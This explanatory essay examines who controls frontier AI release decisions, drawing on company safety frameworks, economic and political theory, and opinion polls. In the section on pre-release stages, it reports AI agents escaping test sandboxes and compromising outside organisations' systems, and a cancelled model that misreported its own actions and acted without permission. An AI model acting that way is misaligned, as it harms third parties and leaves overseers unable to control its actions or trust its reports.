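# Who decides when powerful AI is released: public and stakeholder influence over developers

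## What is a release decision, and who makes it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each largely decides for itself when to release a new one, meaning when to make it available to people outside the company. That decision affects many people besides the company's customers. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help people defend a hospital's computers or attack them, and neither the hospital nor its patients had any part in the decision to release it.

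### From closed to open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the ways to release a model into six levels of openness. More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and study the system but leave the developer less able to address misuse.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still monitor, restrict or undo | Example |
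|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything, since only its own staff use the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access, or larger versions, over time | It can hold back the next step; earlier steps may be past recall | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | It can watch use, filter answers, close accounts and withdraw the model | ChatGPT |
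| Cloud or programming interface | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes with further training | The same, with limits on how much each user can do | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, without some components such as the training data | Very little: it can stop offering the file but cannot recall copies | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, its data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

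Developers lose the most control over a model when they let outsiders download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before this kind of release, called "open weights", the model runs on machines under the developer's control. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights can run the model in private, remove its content filters and pass it on. Very large models need expensive hardware, which keeps many people from running them, but the developer has no say over who buys that hardware.

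Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. The company can switch the model off overnight, but users keep the code they have already written with it and the methods they have learned from it.

Staged release doesn't quite fit the list, because it describes a schedule, and any kind of access can follow one. It is useful because the developer can stop between steps, but a leak can remove that option. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer can also restrict who gets access, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Solaiman considers these restrictions more reliable for a hosted model, where the company can revoke access, than for a downloadable one, because researchers share files within their circles.

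Keeping a system closed is not automatically the safe choice. Solaiman worries that closed systems leave power over a technology with a few rich companies, whose staff seldom include the people most affected by it. She found that developers had become more closed since 2019, especially large companies with their larger language models. This may be partly because of caution, and partly because more large companies could now build such models and keep them private.

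### What happens before release

A model can do damage before anyone releases it, and companies usually use a model in their own business first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model inside sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, which is release. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

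OpenAI had tightened these arrangements after security incidents between May and July 2026. During the company's internal training and security tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. A rule about release would not have covered these incidents, because the harm to outside organisations happened during testing.

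Internal use also reveals faults that tests miss, which is a reason both to have this stage and to monitor it. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and that the company had paused access.

Since then OpenAI has made some of its stops earlier, during training. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the training phase in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.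 By late September it was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Whoever controls only release acts after others have chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Release still deserves separate attention because it multiplies the number of people who can use a model and, with open weights, nobody can reverse it.

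### The decision inside a company

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that a model's capabilities or risks require before the company develops it further or releases it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company first tests whether a model reaches either of two thresholds, "High" or "Critical", in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well for a Critical model. OpenAI had not yet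 worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need during development, so it committed to halting development of any such model until it had.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, reads a second report on the planned safeguards, and then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can review and reverse a decision.

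Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, divides the work differently. Specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The reports are not timed to releases, and a newly released model gets its own risk analysis between reports only if Anthropic judges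 it significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

On paper, very few of the many people who can slow a release can also stop it. Employees at both companies can report a suspected breach of the rules. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for further tests, but the chief executive doesn't have to wait for them. Anthropic's scaling officer has more authority because the job includes approving deployment decisions, but the company doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. A board can overrule management if it is willing to and learns of the problem in time.

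Who answers for the result is less clear. Both companies identify the office that decides and promise to publish their reasoning, but neither specifies a consequence for a decision-maker who follows the procedure and judges badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or sanction. The frameworks provide a fair amount of answerability.

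The companies also set the thresholds against which they measure their own models. In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. As Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had reached it and what to do next. In established risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before comparing its findings with them. Anthropic has moved some way from that order. In 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with an overall argument about how far a model is from a threshold, arguing that fixed tests may miss new risks or prove too cautious. That reasoning is fair while the science is immature, but the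 change leaves more to the judgement of people with a commercial interest in releasing the model.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it remains free to pause in others. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July. The board approves such changes after consulting the Trust, and no outside authority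 has to agree.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August suggests how much discretion a developer can keep under a written rule. On a strict reading, OpenAI's framework barred further development of a Critical model until the company had specified its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had said only that it could not rule out the capability, responded with a partial halt and tighter controls while it prepared another version of the framework. That may well have been sensible, but OpenAI was interpreting and revising a rule it had written itself.

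Companies sometimes decide not to release their own models. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as routine, since the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality both favoured cancelling the release, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when customers badly want a dangerous model.

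### Warning, stopping and outside influence

Rosenbacke and colleagues use a demanding definition of control. It requires an identifiable person who can detect serious problems, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. When a release can't be reversed, as with published weights, control has to be exercised by stopping it beforehand.

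Much of what companies describe as outside oversight falls short of this, because the outsiders can only warn. Anthropic promises a full external review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic degree and its public version omits important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their criticism. Their comments will normally arrive after the chief executive has decided, and the company does not have to wait for them.

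Anthropic has named bank supervision as a model for its plan to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has three things the plan lacks: pay that does not depend on the bank's goodwill, a known sequence of steps from question to warning to order, and the power, as a last step, to freeze a product or block a dividend. They could find no developer that had described an outsider with the power to stop anything. They propose a supervisor with stop authority, but their case rests on analogies with older institutions, and they concede that theory does not prove it would work. They also concede that a supervisor may not use its power. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest measure.

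Outsiders can influence a release by voice, by conditions or by veto. Outsiders have a voice when they can express their views, for example by answering a company's request for comments or publishing a warning as an evaluator, but the company still makes the decision. Conditions shape how a release happens, for example by requiring the developer to run tests first, limit access to vetted users or keep monitoring. A veto can stop a release, but it does not let its holder choose what the company builds instead. A company has full discretion when outsiders have at most a voice and cannot prevent, delay or set conditions on what it does. A government may hold a power that the public does not, and in 2026 the US government's influence over releases grew much faster than the public's.

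The value of a voice, a condition or a veto depends on the kind of release and on timing. A monitoring condition is useful while the model runs on the developer's servers, but does very little once outsiders have the weights. A veto over open weights has to be used before publication, and a veto over release alone does not restrict training or internal use. A company gives up least by granting a voice, which has more influence when backed by the power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a regulator's warning carries little weight with people who know that no order will follow.

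## Should the company alone decide?

Hardly anyone argues that a frontier AI developer should have full discretion over release. Anyone defending that position has to draw on older arguments about business and technology in general, and the people who made those arguments usually set limits on them.

### Property and free enterprise

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution beyond what the law requires and the company's own interest justifies is taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Friedman objected that nobody elected the executive to do this and that the executive's training doesn't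 prepare him for it.

This view rests on a contrast between markets and politics. In an ideal market, nobody can coerce anybody else, and anyone who would not gain from a deal can stay out of it. In politics, those who lose a vote have to go along with the result. Friedman preferred the market's unanimity wherever it was feasible, but admitted that sometimes it was not.

A chatbot that gives its own subscriber bad advice fits this picture fairly well, but an attack on a hospital by someone using a model does not, because the hospital was never party to the deal and could not opt out. By Friedman's test, unanimity is missing in the hospital's case, so politics has a legitimate role. He asked companies to maximise profit only within "the rules of the game", and he treated pollution limits as a matter for law. His argument defends a company that follows the rules, but it doesn't settle what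 the rules on release should be.

It also fits poorly with how the leading AI companies describe themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they weigh the interests of humanity when they decide what to release. Friedman accepted that owners might found a company, such as a hospital or a school, for a purpose other than profit. But he thought that executives who impose costs on others for social ends become civil servants in effect, and that civil servants must be "selected through a political process". An executive who decides how much cyber risk strangers should bear in exchange for better software comes close to that description.

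### What a central authority cannot know

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives a different reason for leaving decisions to private parties. The knowledge an economy needs is never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine stands idle. This knowledge changes daily and is lost in statistics, so a central planner can't collect it. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn the rest of what he needs to know from prices. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users economise without having to know why.

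For AI, this is a good argument against an agency that tries to choose which models should exist, because a translator, a bank's security team and a chemist will each find uses that no reviewer would have listed.

The argument is weaker when applied to safety. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody then has to choose them. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is largely a scientific question. Prices don't help much either. The price of tin reflects scarcity because everyone who needs tin has to pay for it, but the price of a model subscription doesn't reflect the risk to people who will never subscribe.

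Developers often lack the local knowledge that Hayek thought decisions should draw on. A hospital's technicians know which of its machines run outdated software, so his reasoning gives a company grounds to ask them before it releases a hacking tool. Hayek was also defending competition among many separate planners. He described monopoly, in which organised industries do the planning, as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. A market with a handful of frontier developers is less competitive than the one he had in mind.

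### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016) argues that the law should allow experiments with new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should bear the burden of proof. He opposes the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is harmless before they may sell it.

Thierer's main reason is that societies learn by trial and error, and rules designed to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones. Delay also harms people, since new products often replace more dangerous old ones. He also distrusts public fear, because people worry more about plane crashes and shark attacks than about car crashes and falls from ladders, and established companies exploit such fears to keep out rivals. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing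 health information with its $99 genetic test.

According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, applying this position to AI would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself. Thierer has not softened his view. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attack a US bill that would pause AI development, create a federal department to control it and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

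Trial and error works if people survive the error and can correct it, but a developer can't correct an error once it has published a model's weights. Thierer accepts this kind of exception to trial and error. He thinks precaution may make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he mentions government restrictions on uranium and bazookas.

Thierer's condition that a harm be "highly probable" is difficult to apply to frontier AI. A release with a 1% chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, but it would not meet that condition. Thierer also recommends weighing costs against benefits in each case, which could justify a restriction that his conditions would rule out. The burden of proof matters a great deal because the developer holds most of the evidence. If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, they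 may have to do so without having been able to examine it.

### Paying for harm afterwards

People who would let companies decide when to release AI often reply that the courts can deal with harm. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care, and it can use its own knowledge of the product without waiting for an official.

Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. The developer's knowledge favours liability, but liability works less well when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for or so hard to trace that victims are unlikely to sue. In the formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use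 of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither instrument alone reduced risk to the right level, because the regulator knew too little and the injurer might avoid paying for part of the harm.

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this weakens the injurer's incentive to prevent harm. As a made-up example, suppose a company can pay at most $100 billion, and a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $1 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk for $2 billion would spare society $10 billion of expected harm, yet the company would save money by skipping it.

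There is a similar gap between the real figures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats an award of about $20 billion as one that insurers could feasibly cover in full or for the most part. OpenAI's threshold for severe economic harm is at least ten times as high.

Some developers could now pay far more than $20 billion. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, cites a report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. That weakens the objection for mid-sized disasters. However, a valuation is not cash, and a company would lose much of its value after causing a catastrophe. The article also points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds rely on money to make good the harm afterwards, which it cannot do for people who have died.

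Liability is also weak when harm is hard to trace to a developer. If criminals break into a hospital with the help of a downloaded model, investigators may never learn which model it was, and a court may decide that the criminals alone are to blame. Liability is therefore most effective when the harm is moderate and the victim can identify the product. Some advocates of light regulation would limit it further. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

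### The danger of political abuse

A government that can stop a dangerous release can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects an agency that vets models to fall under the influence of the industry or politicians. He thinks retaliation is especially tempting with AI because the models produce speech. His main example is the US government's use of export controls in June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 model for several weeks. He objects that the government had no public standard and gave companies no way to appeal. Thierer had the same worry about "politically unfavored actors", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*,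 adds that informal vetoes favour well-connected companies and stop everyone else from planning.

I find no way to dismiss this concern by pointing to the size of the risk.

A greater danger makes a power to block releases more useful, but it also gives officials a better excuse to misuse that power. Still, most people who raise this concern want a better-designed power. Londoño regards pre-approval as undesirable, but he asks Congress for a statute with clear limits, published reasons and a chance to appeal. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, says a licensing regime would concentrate too much power over such a general technology, but that laissez-faire is unlikely to work either. The events of 2026 also suggest that a lack of legislation does not protect a company's discretion, since the government acted anyway, using a law designed for something else.

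### Risk without consent

One argument against leaving the decision to the company is that other people bear the risk. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders draws on three years of work at OpenAI to argue that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Estimated benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because the estimate could easily be off by more than that. Benefits ten times as large might be enough if the developer is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold error and independent reviewers have checked its reasoning. Saunders therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Thierer puts it on the critic.

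Requiring consent from every person a product puts at risk is unworkable. Every new car endangers pedestrians, and there would be no cars if each pedestrian had to agree first. But pedestrians live under vehicle and traffic laws that their representatives made and can change, and many of them also drive, so the risk is roughly mutual. With frontier models, developers largely write their own rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a release. The car comparison is therefore a good argument against a referendum on every model, but a much weaker one against public rules for models in general.

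In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone whose interests a decision may affect should have a say in it, which goes further than requiring consent to risk. A group can't vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote, so membership needs another basis, and Goodin thought being affected was the best one. He recognized that the principle, followed strictly, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, and he considered fallbacks such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

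It is hard to decide who counts as affected by a model release. The principle also doesn't inherently favor caution, because withholding a model affects people too, including a patient whose treatment it might have helped to discover. And a "say" could mean anything from a hearing to a veto. Goodin's argument gives outsiders a claim to take part in the decision, but a company can't use it to determine whether to release a model.

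### Guardians and private power

Even someone who accepts that claim may want to leave the decision to the people who understand the technology, because they think the public would use its say badly. Voters can be short-sighted or wrong about technology, and they may turn against a useful model after one frightening news story.

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for rule by a minority that claims superior knowledge and virtue. He applied the idea to decisions about nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and traced it back to Plato in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need technical knowledge, sound moral judgement and a reliable wish to serve the common good, and Dahl argued that people can have the first without the other two. An engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance that an AI model will help an attacker.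 But deciding whether faster medical research is worth that chance means weighing people's interests, which engineers have no special training in.

Dahl did not want voters to do the experts' work. A patient can follow a surgeon's advice and still refuse the operation or find another surgeon. In the same way, the public can delegate the testing of models as long as it can take the decision back, which it cannot do if the company has full discretion.

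This only partly answers the worry about foolish voters. Executives have the same psychological biases, and investors also push them to focus on the short term. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Still, if a ban delays a cure, people die in the meantime and repeal won't bring them back, so the public's ability to correct its mistakes is worth less than it first appears.

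Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) examines employers' power to regulate what workers say and do, sometimes even off duty, without answering to them. The comparison with AI companies is loose, because a developer doesn't give the public orders and can't fire them. Workers can also resign, while the public has no equivalent way out. But both kinds of power are arbitrary. A developer may take the public's interests seriously, and several do, but it could stop at any time, so the public depends on its goodwill even while it behaves well. Rules, published reasons and a right to challenge the developer's decisions would all reduce that dependence without requiring the state to own the company.

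Another problem is conflict of interest, so Saunders wants at least some people without a stake to be involved in any high-risk decision. He thinks that even without a financial interest, people who have spent years building a system and making it safe struggle to judge its dangers. He recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level, and that a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to do so. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such a model.

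Companies also have a financial reason to avoid pausing a release. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A pause would delay revenue, but most of these payments would still be due. This doesn't show that companies decide badly, and OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials have skewed incentives too, because the public blames them more for allowing a disaster than for delaying a cure. The sensible response is to involve people with different biases, which a company can't do by adding another internal committee.

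### Five developers, one technology

Even if every developer were careful and devoted to the common good, leaving the decision to each of them could go wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The more people there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is mistaken.

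If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of misjudging a harmful technology as safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If at least three of the five have to agree that the technology is safe before anyone may release it, the chance falls to 0.9%.

The same arithmetic can also be an argument against caution. Suppose the technology is good, and each of five developers has a 40% chance of misjudging it as harmful. If each is free to release it, the technology stays unreleased only when all five make the mistake, which happens 1% of the time. A majority rule would block it 32% of the time.

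| Who decides | Harmful technology released (10% error each) | Good technology blocked (40% error each) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may release | 41% | 1% |
| One developer decides for all | 10% | 40% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 32% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 92% |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common each kind of technology is. If harmful and good technologies are equally common, majority rule is better than free choice whenever the harm from releasing a bad one is more than about three-quarters of the loss to society from missing a good one. If good technologies are ten times as common, the harm has to be nearly eight times that loss. Thierer's default therefore suits ordinary software, where most products are useful and the bad ones do limited damage. It is much less suited to an irreversible release that could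 cause a catastrophe. Hayek's competition involves the same trade-off, because letting anyone act makes it likely that somebody finds a good opportunity and also that somebody makes a terrible mistake.

These numbers rest on assumptions that frontier AI only partly meets. Developers' errors are not independent, since the companies use similar methods and often similar tests. If all five always made the same mistake, the harmful technology would be released 10% of the time under any of the four rules, and voting would not reduce the risk. Developers also do not act only for the common good. If commercial pressure raised each one's chance of wrongly approving a release from 10% to 30%, the harmful technology would be released 83% of the time under free choice and 16% under majority rule. A vote among companies that all want to sell is therefore much weaker protection than the original example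 suggests.

The model also assumes that a single release does all the damage, no matter who makes it. That nearly fits the release of open weights. It fits hosted access for vetted users less well, and Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when an action is reversible.

Their remedy, a "principle of conformity", is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, discount their own optimism, or defer to a law or a vote. Discounting needs no communication. A developer that would be the only one to release should consider what the others might have noticed. In one version of the model with four developers, each should release only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

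The main objection to the principle comes from history, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop, and following the principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and argues that society already punishes dissenters enough. In response to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures. As an example of a failure, they cite Thomas Austin, who imported a few rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting.

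The post's argument depends on strong existing pressure against acting alone, which Semmelweis and Tubman both faced. An AI company that releases before its rivals can expect customers and investment, so the argument is weaker for AI releases than for most of history.

### Bounded, shared or removed

People who reject full discretion for the company often fail to distinguish three conclusions: setting legal limits on the company's discretion, sharing the decision with others, and taking the decision away from the company altogether. The arguments against full discretion do not support all three equally.

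Bounding discretion means setting limits and letting the company decide within them. A law might forbid release above some level of risk without particular safeguards, or require insurance. This is the easiest of the three conclusions to defend. It follows from the gaps in liability and from the claims of people who never agreed to the risk, and it is compatible with Friedman's rules of the game and Thierer's exception for catastrophes. It doesn't require officials to know more than the developer about every model, though somebody still has to set a sensible limit.

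Sharing the decision means that a particular release needs the participation or agreement of others. Conflict of interest and the unilateralist's curse are both reasons to share it, and they are strongest when nobody can undo a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act favours release, because it leaves out people who could have built the technology but decided against it. They mention including everyone affected, but do not settle the question. Giving each affected person a veto would be a mistake, because a unanimity rule among only five decision-makers blocks a good technology 92% of the time (bottom row of the table).

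The case for taking the decision away from the company also assumes that whoever receives it will judge better and won't abuse it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that letting any one person decide, even the tallest, would lift the unilateralist's curse. But everyone is then exposed to that person's errors, which in the example means a 10% chance of releasing something harmful and a 40% chance of blocking something good. Ball objects to nationalising the frontier companies on more practical grounds. A government project might struggle to employ the foreign researchers who make up as much as half of the companies' research staff, and taxpayers might not want to fund the data centres.

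A government power to block releases could belong under any of these headings, depending on its design. Anthropic itself supports such a power in principle, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The company keeps limited discretion if officials may block only a model that fails a published test, and a court can check that they applied the test correctly. But if officials may block any model that worries them, the government makes the final decision, even if the company still announces it.

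## Who is the public here, and what does it want?

Anyone who wants to give the public a say over AI releases has to specify which public, and a vote can't settle that. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. When a region wants to leave a country, for example, its residents may vote to leave while the country as a whole votes to stay, and the results don't show which vote should decide.

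### Where to draw the boundary

If a company in California is about to release a model worldwide, the public that gets a say could be everyone the release affects, everyone who has to obey the rules on releases, or the citizens of the company's country.

Goodin's all-affected principle would give a say to a nurse in Kenya if the model could help someone attack her hospital's computers, and to a patient in Brazil if it could speed up research on his disease. But nobody can list these people before the decision. If the company publishes the weights, nearly anyone might suffer an attack, but if it gives access only to a few American banks, the release affects far fewer people. So who should have a say depends on what those people decide. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, or work out whether the nurse's vote should weigh more than that of someone with less at stake.

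A narrower principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey the rules, on the grounds that laws coerce people and people should have some control over what coerces them. A US law on AI releases would bind the company and everyone else in the United States, so Americans would have a say. The Kenyan nurse would not, even though an attack could close her hospital. She would have a say only over rules she has to obey, such as the company's terms of use if she is a customer. Export controls are a harder case. They can stop people abroad from using a model, and those people have no vote on the law, but it is debatable whether losing access in this way counts as being subject to it.

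Leaving the decision to the citizens of the developer's country is the easiest of the three options to carry out but the hardest to justify in principle. The United States, for example, already has elections, courts and a legislature that can compel a company to act. But where a company is based is a poor reason for Americans to decide what risks Kenyans bear, and American voters have little incentive to consider harm in Kenya. If the company is in California, it also isn't obvious whether the relevant citizens are Californians or all Americans.

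Other countries can make up for some of this. If a model is hosted, Kenya can set terms for its own territory, and the developer can refuse to serve users there. Those terms can protect Kenyan users from a bad product, but they don't stop an attacker who uses the model from another country. If the weights are open, the terms don't protect Kenyan users either. People abroad therefore have their strongest claim to a say when a company wants to publish weights. Short of giving them votes, US authorities could at least count foreign harm when they assess such a release.

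### Stakeholders and citizens

Companies and agencies that want outside views often avoid the boundary problem by inviting stakeholders, meaning people or groups with an identifiable interest in the outcome. A regulator might bring together hospitals, security firms, software companies and patient groups to discuss a model. Each knows its own interests in detail, which is useful, but someone has to choose which interests to include and how much weight to give each.

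Representing the public means treating people as equals, whatever their stake, and choosing representatives by election or by lot. Those representatives then have to weigh all the interests together. A patient may stand to gain from faster medical research but also be treated at a hospital that attackers could shut down. A stakeholder meeting might seat a different group for each interest, but as a citizen she has to decide which matters more to her.

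Organised interests are also much easier to hear. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $1 billion and save 300 million people $50 each. The public would gain $15 billion, three times what the companies would lose. Each company could sensibly spend millions on fighting the rule, but hardly anyone would give up a weekend for $50, especially as they would get the money whether or not they helped. The companies also have staff who follow the subject all year, and officials need their technical information. People who will suffer a cyberattack in three years don't know it yet, so they can't organise.

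AI developers' everyday practice also favours customers. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. While 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved such people. Typical end users had been involved by 58%.

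The 28% and the 4% are both shares of the whole sample. Of the 37 people who expected an effect on the public, about three (8%) did something about it, compared with 2% of everyone else. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

The sample also provides little evidence about frontier developers. About three-quarters of the respondents came from an online research panel, 84% lived in Europe and 82% were men. Most of their systems were for internal use by an organisation. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it, so the practice may be even rarer than it was in the sample.

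The interviews help explain the gap. Nearly all the interviewees described objectives set by their management or a customer, and none had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. Outsiders mostly came in later to try prototypes, when only smaller changes were possible. One interviewee had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the bad press.

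Projects designed to be participatory do better, but they also tend to reach the people closest to the system. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli et al., 2025) reviewed 37 such projects and found that they mostly recruited end users or the workers who create and label data. Some left out people who were hard to engage or less directly connected to the system, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers.

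### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls include people whom no AI company has asked for input, and large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules even if those rules slow AI development. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a nationally representative 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on US technological competitiveness. In the survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules.

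A Quinnipiac University poll in autumn 2026 produced a similar result. According to El Balad's Arabic-language news report *86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies*, 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 81% put safety ahead of keeping the lead in innovation.

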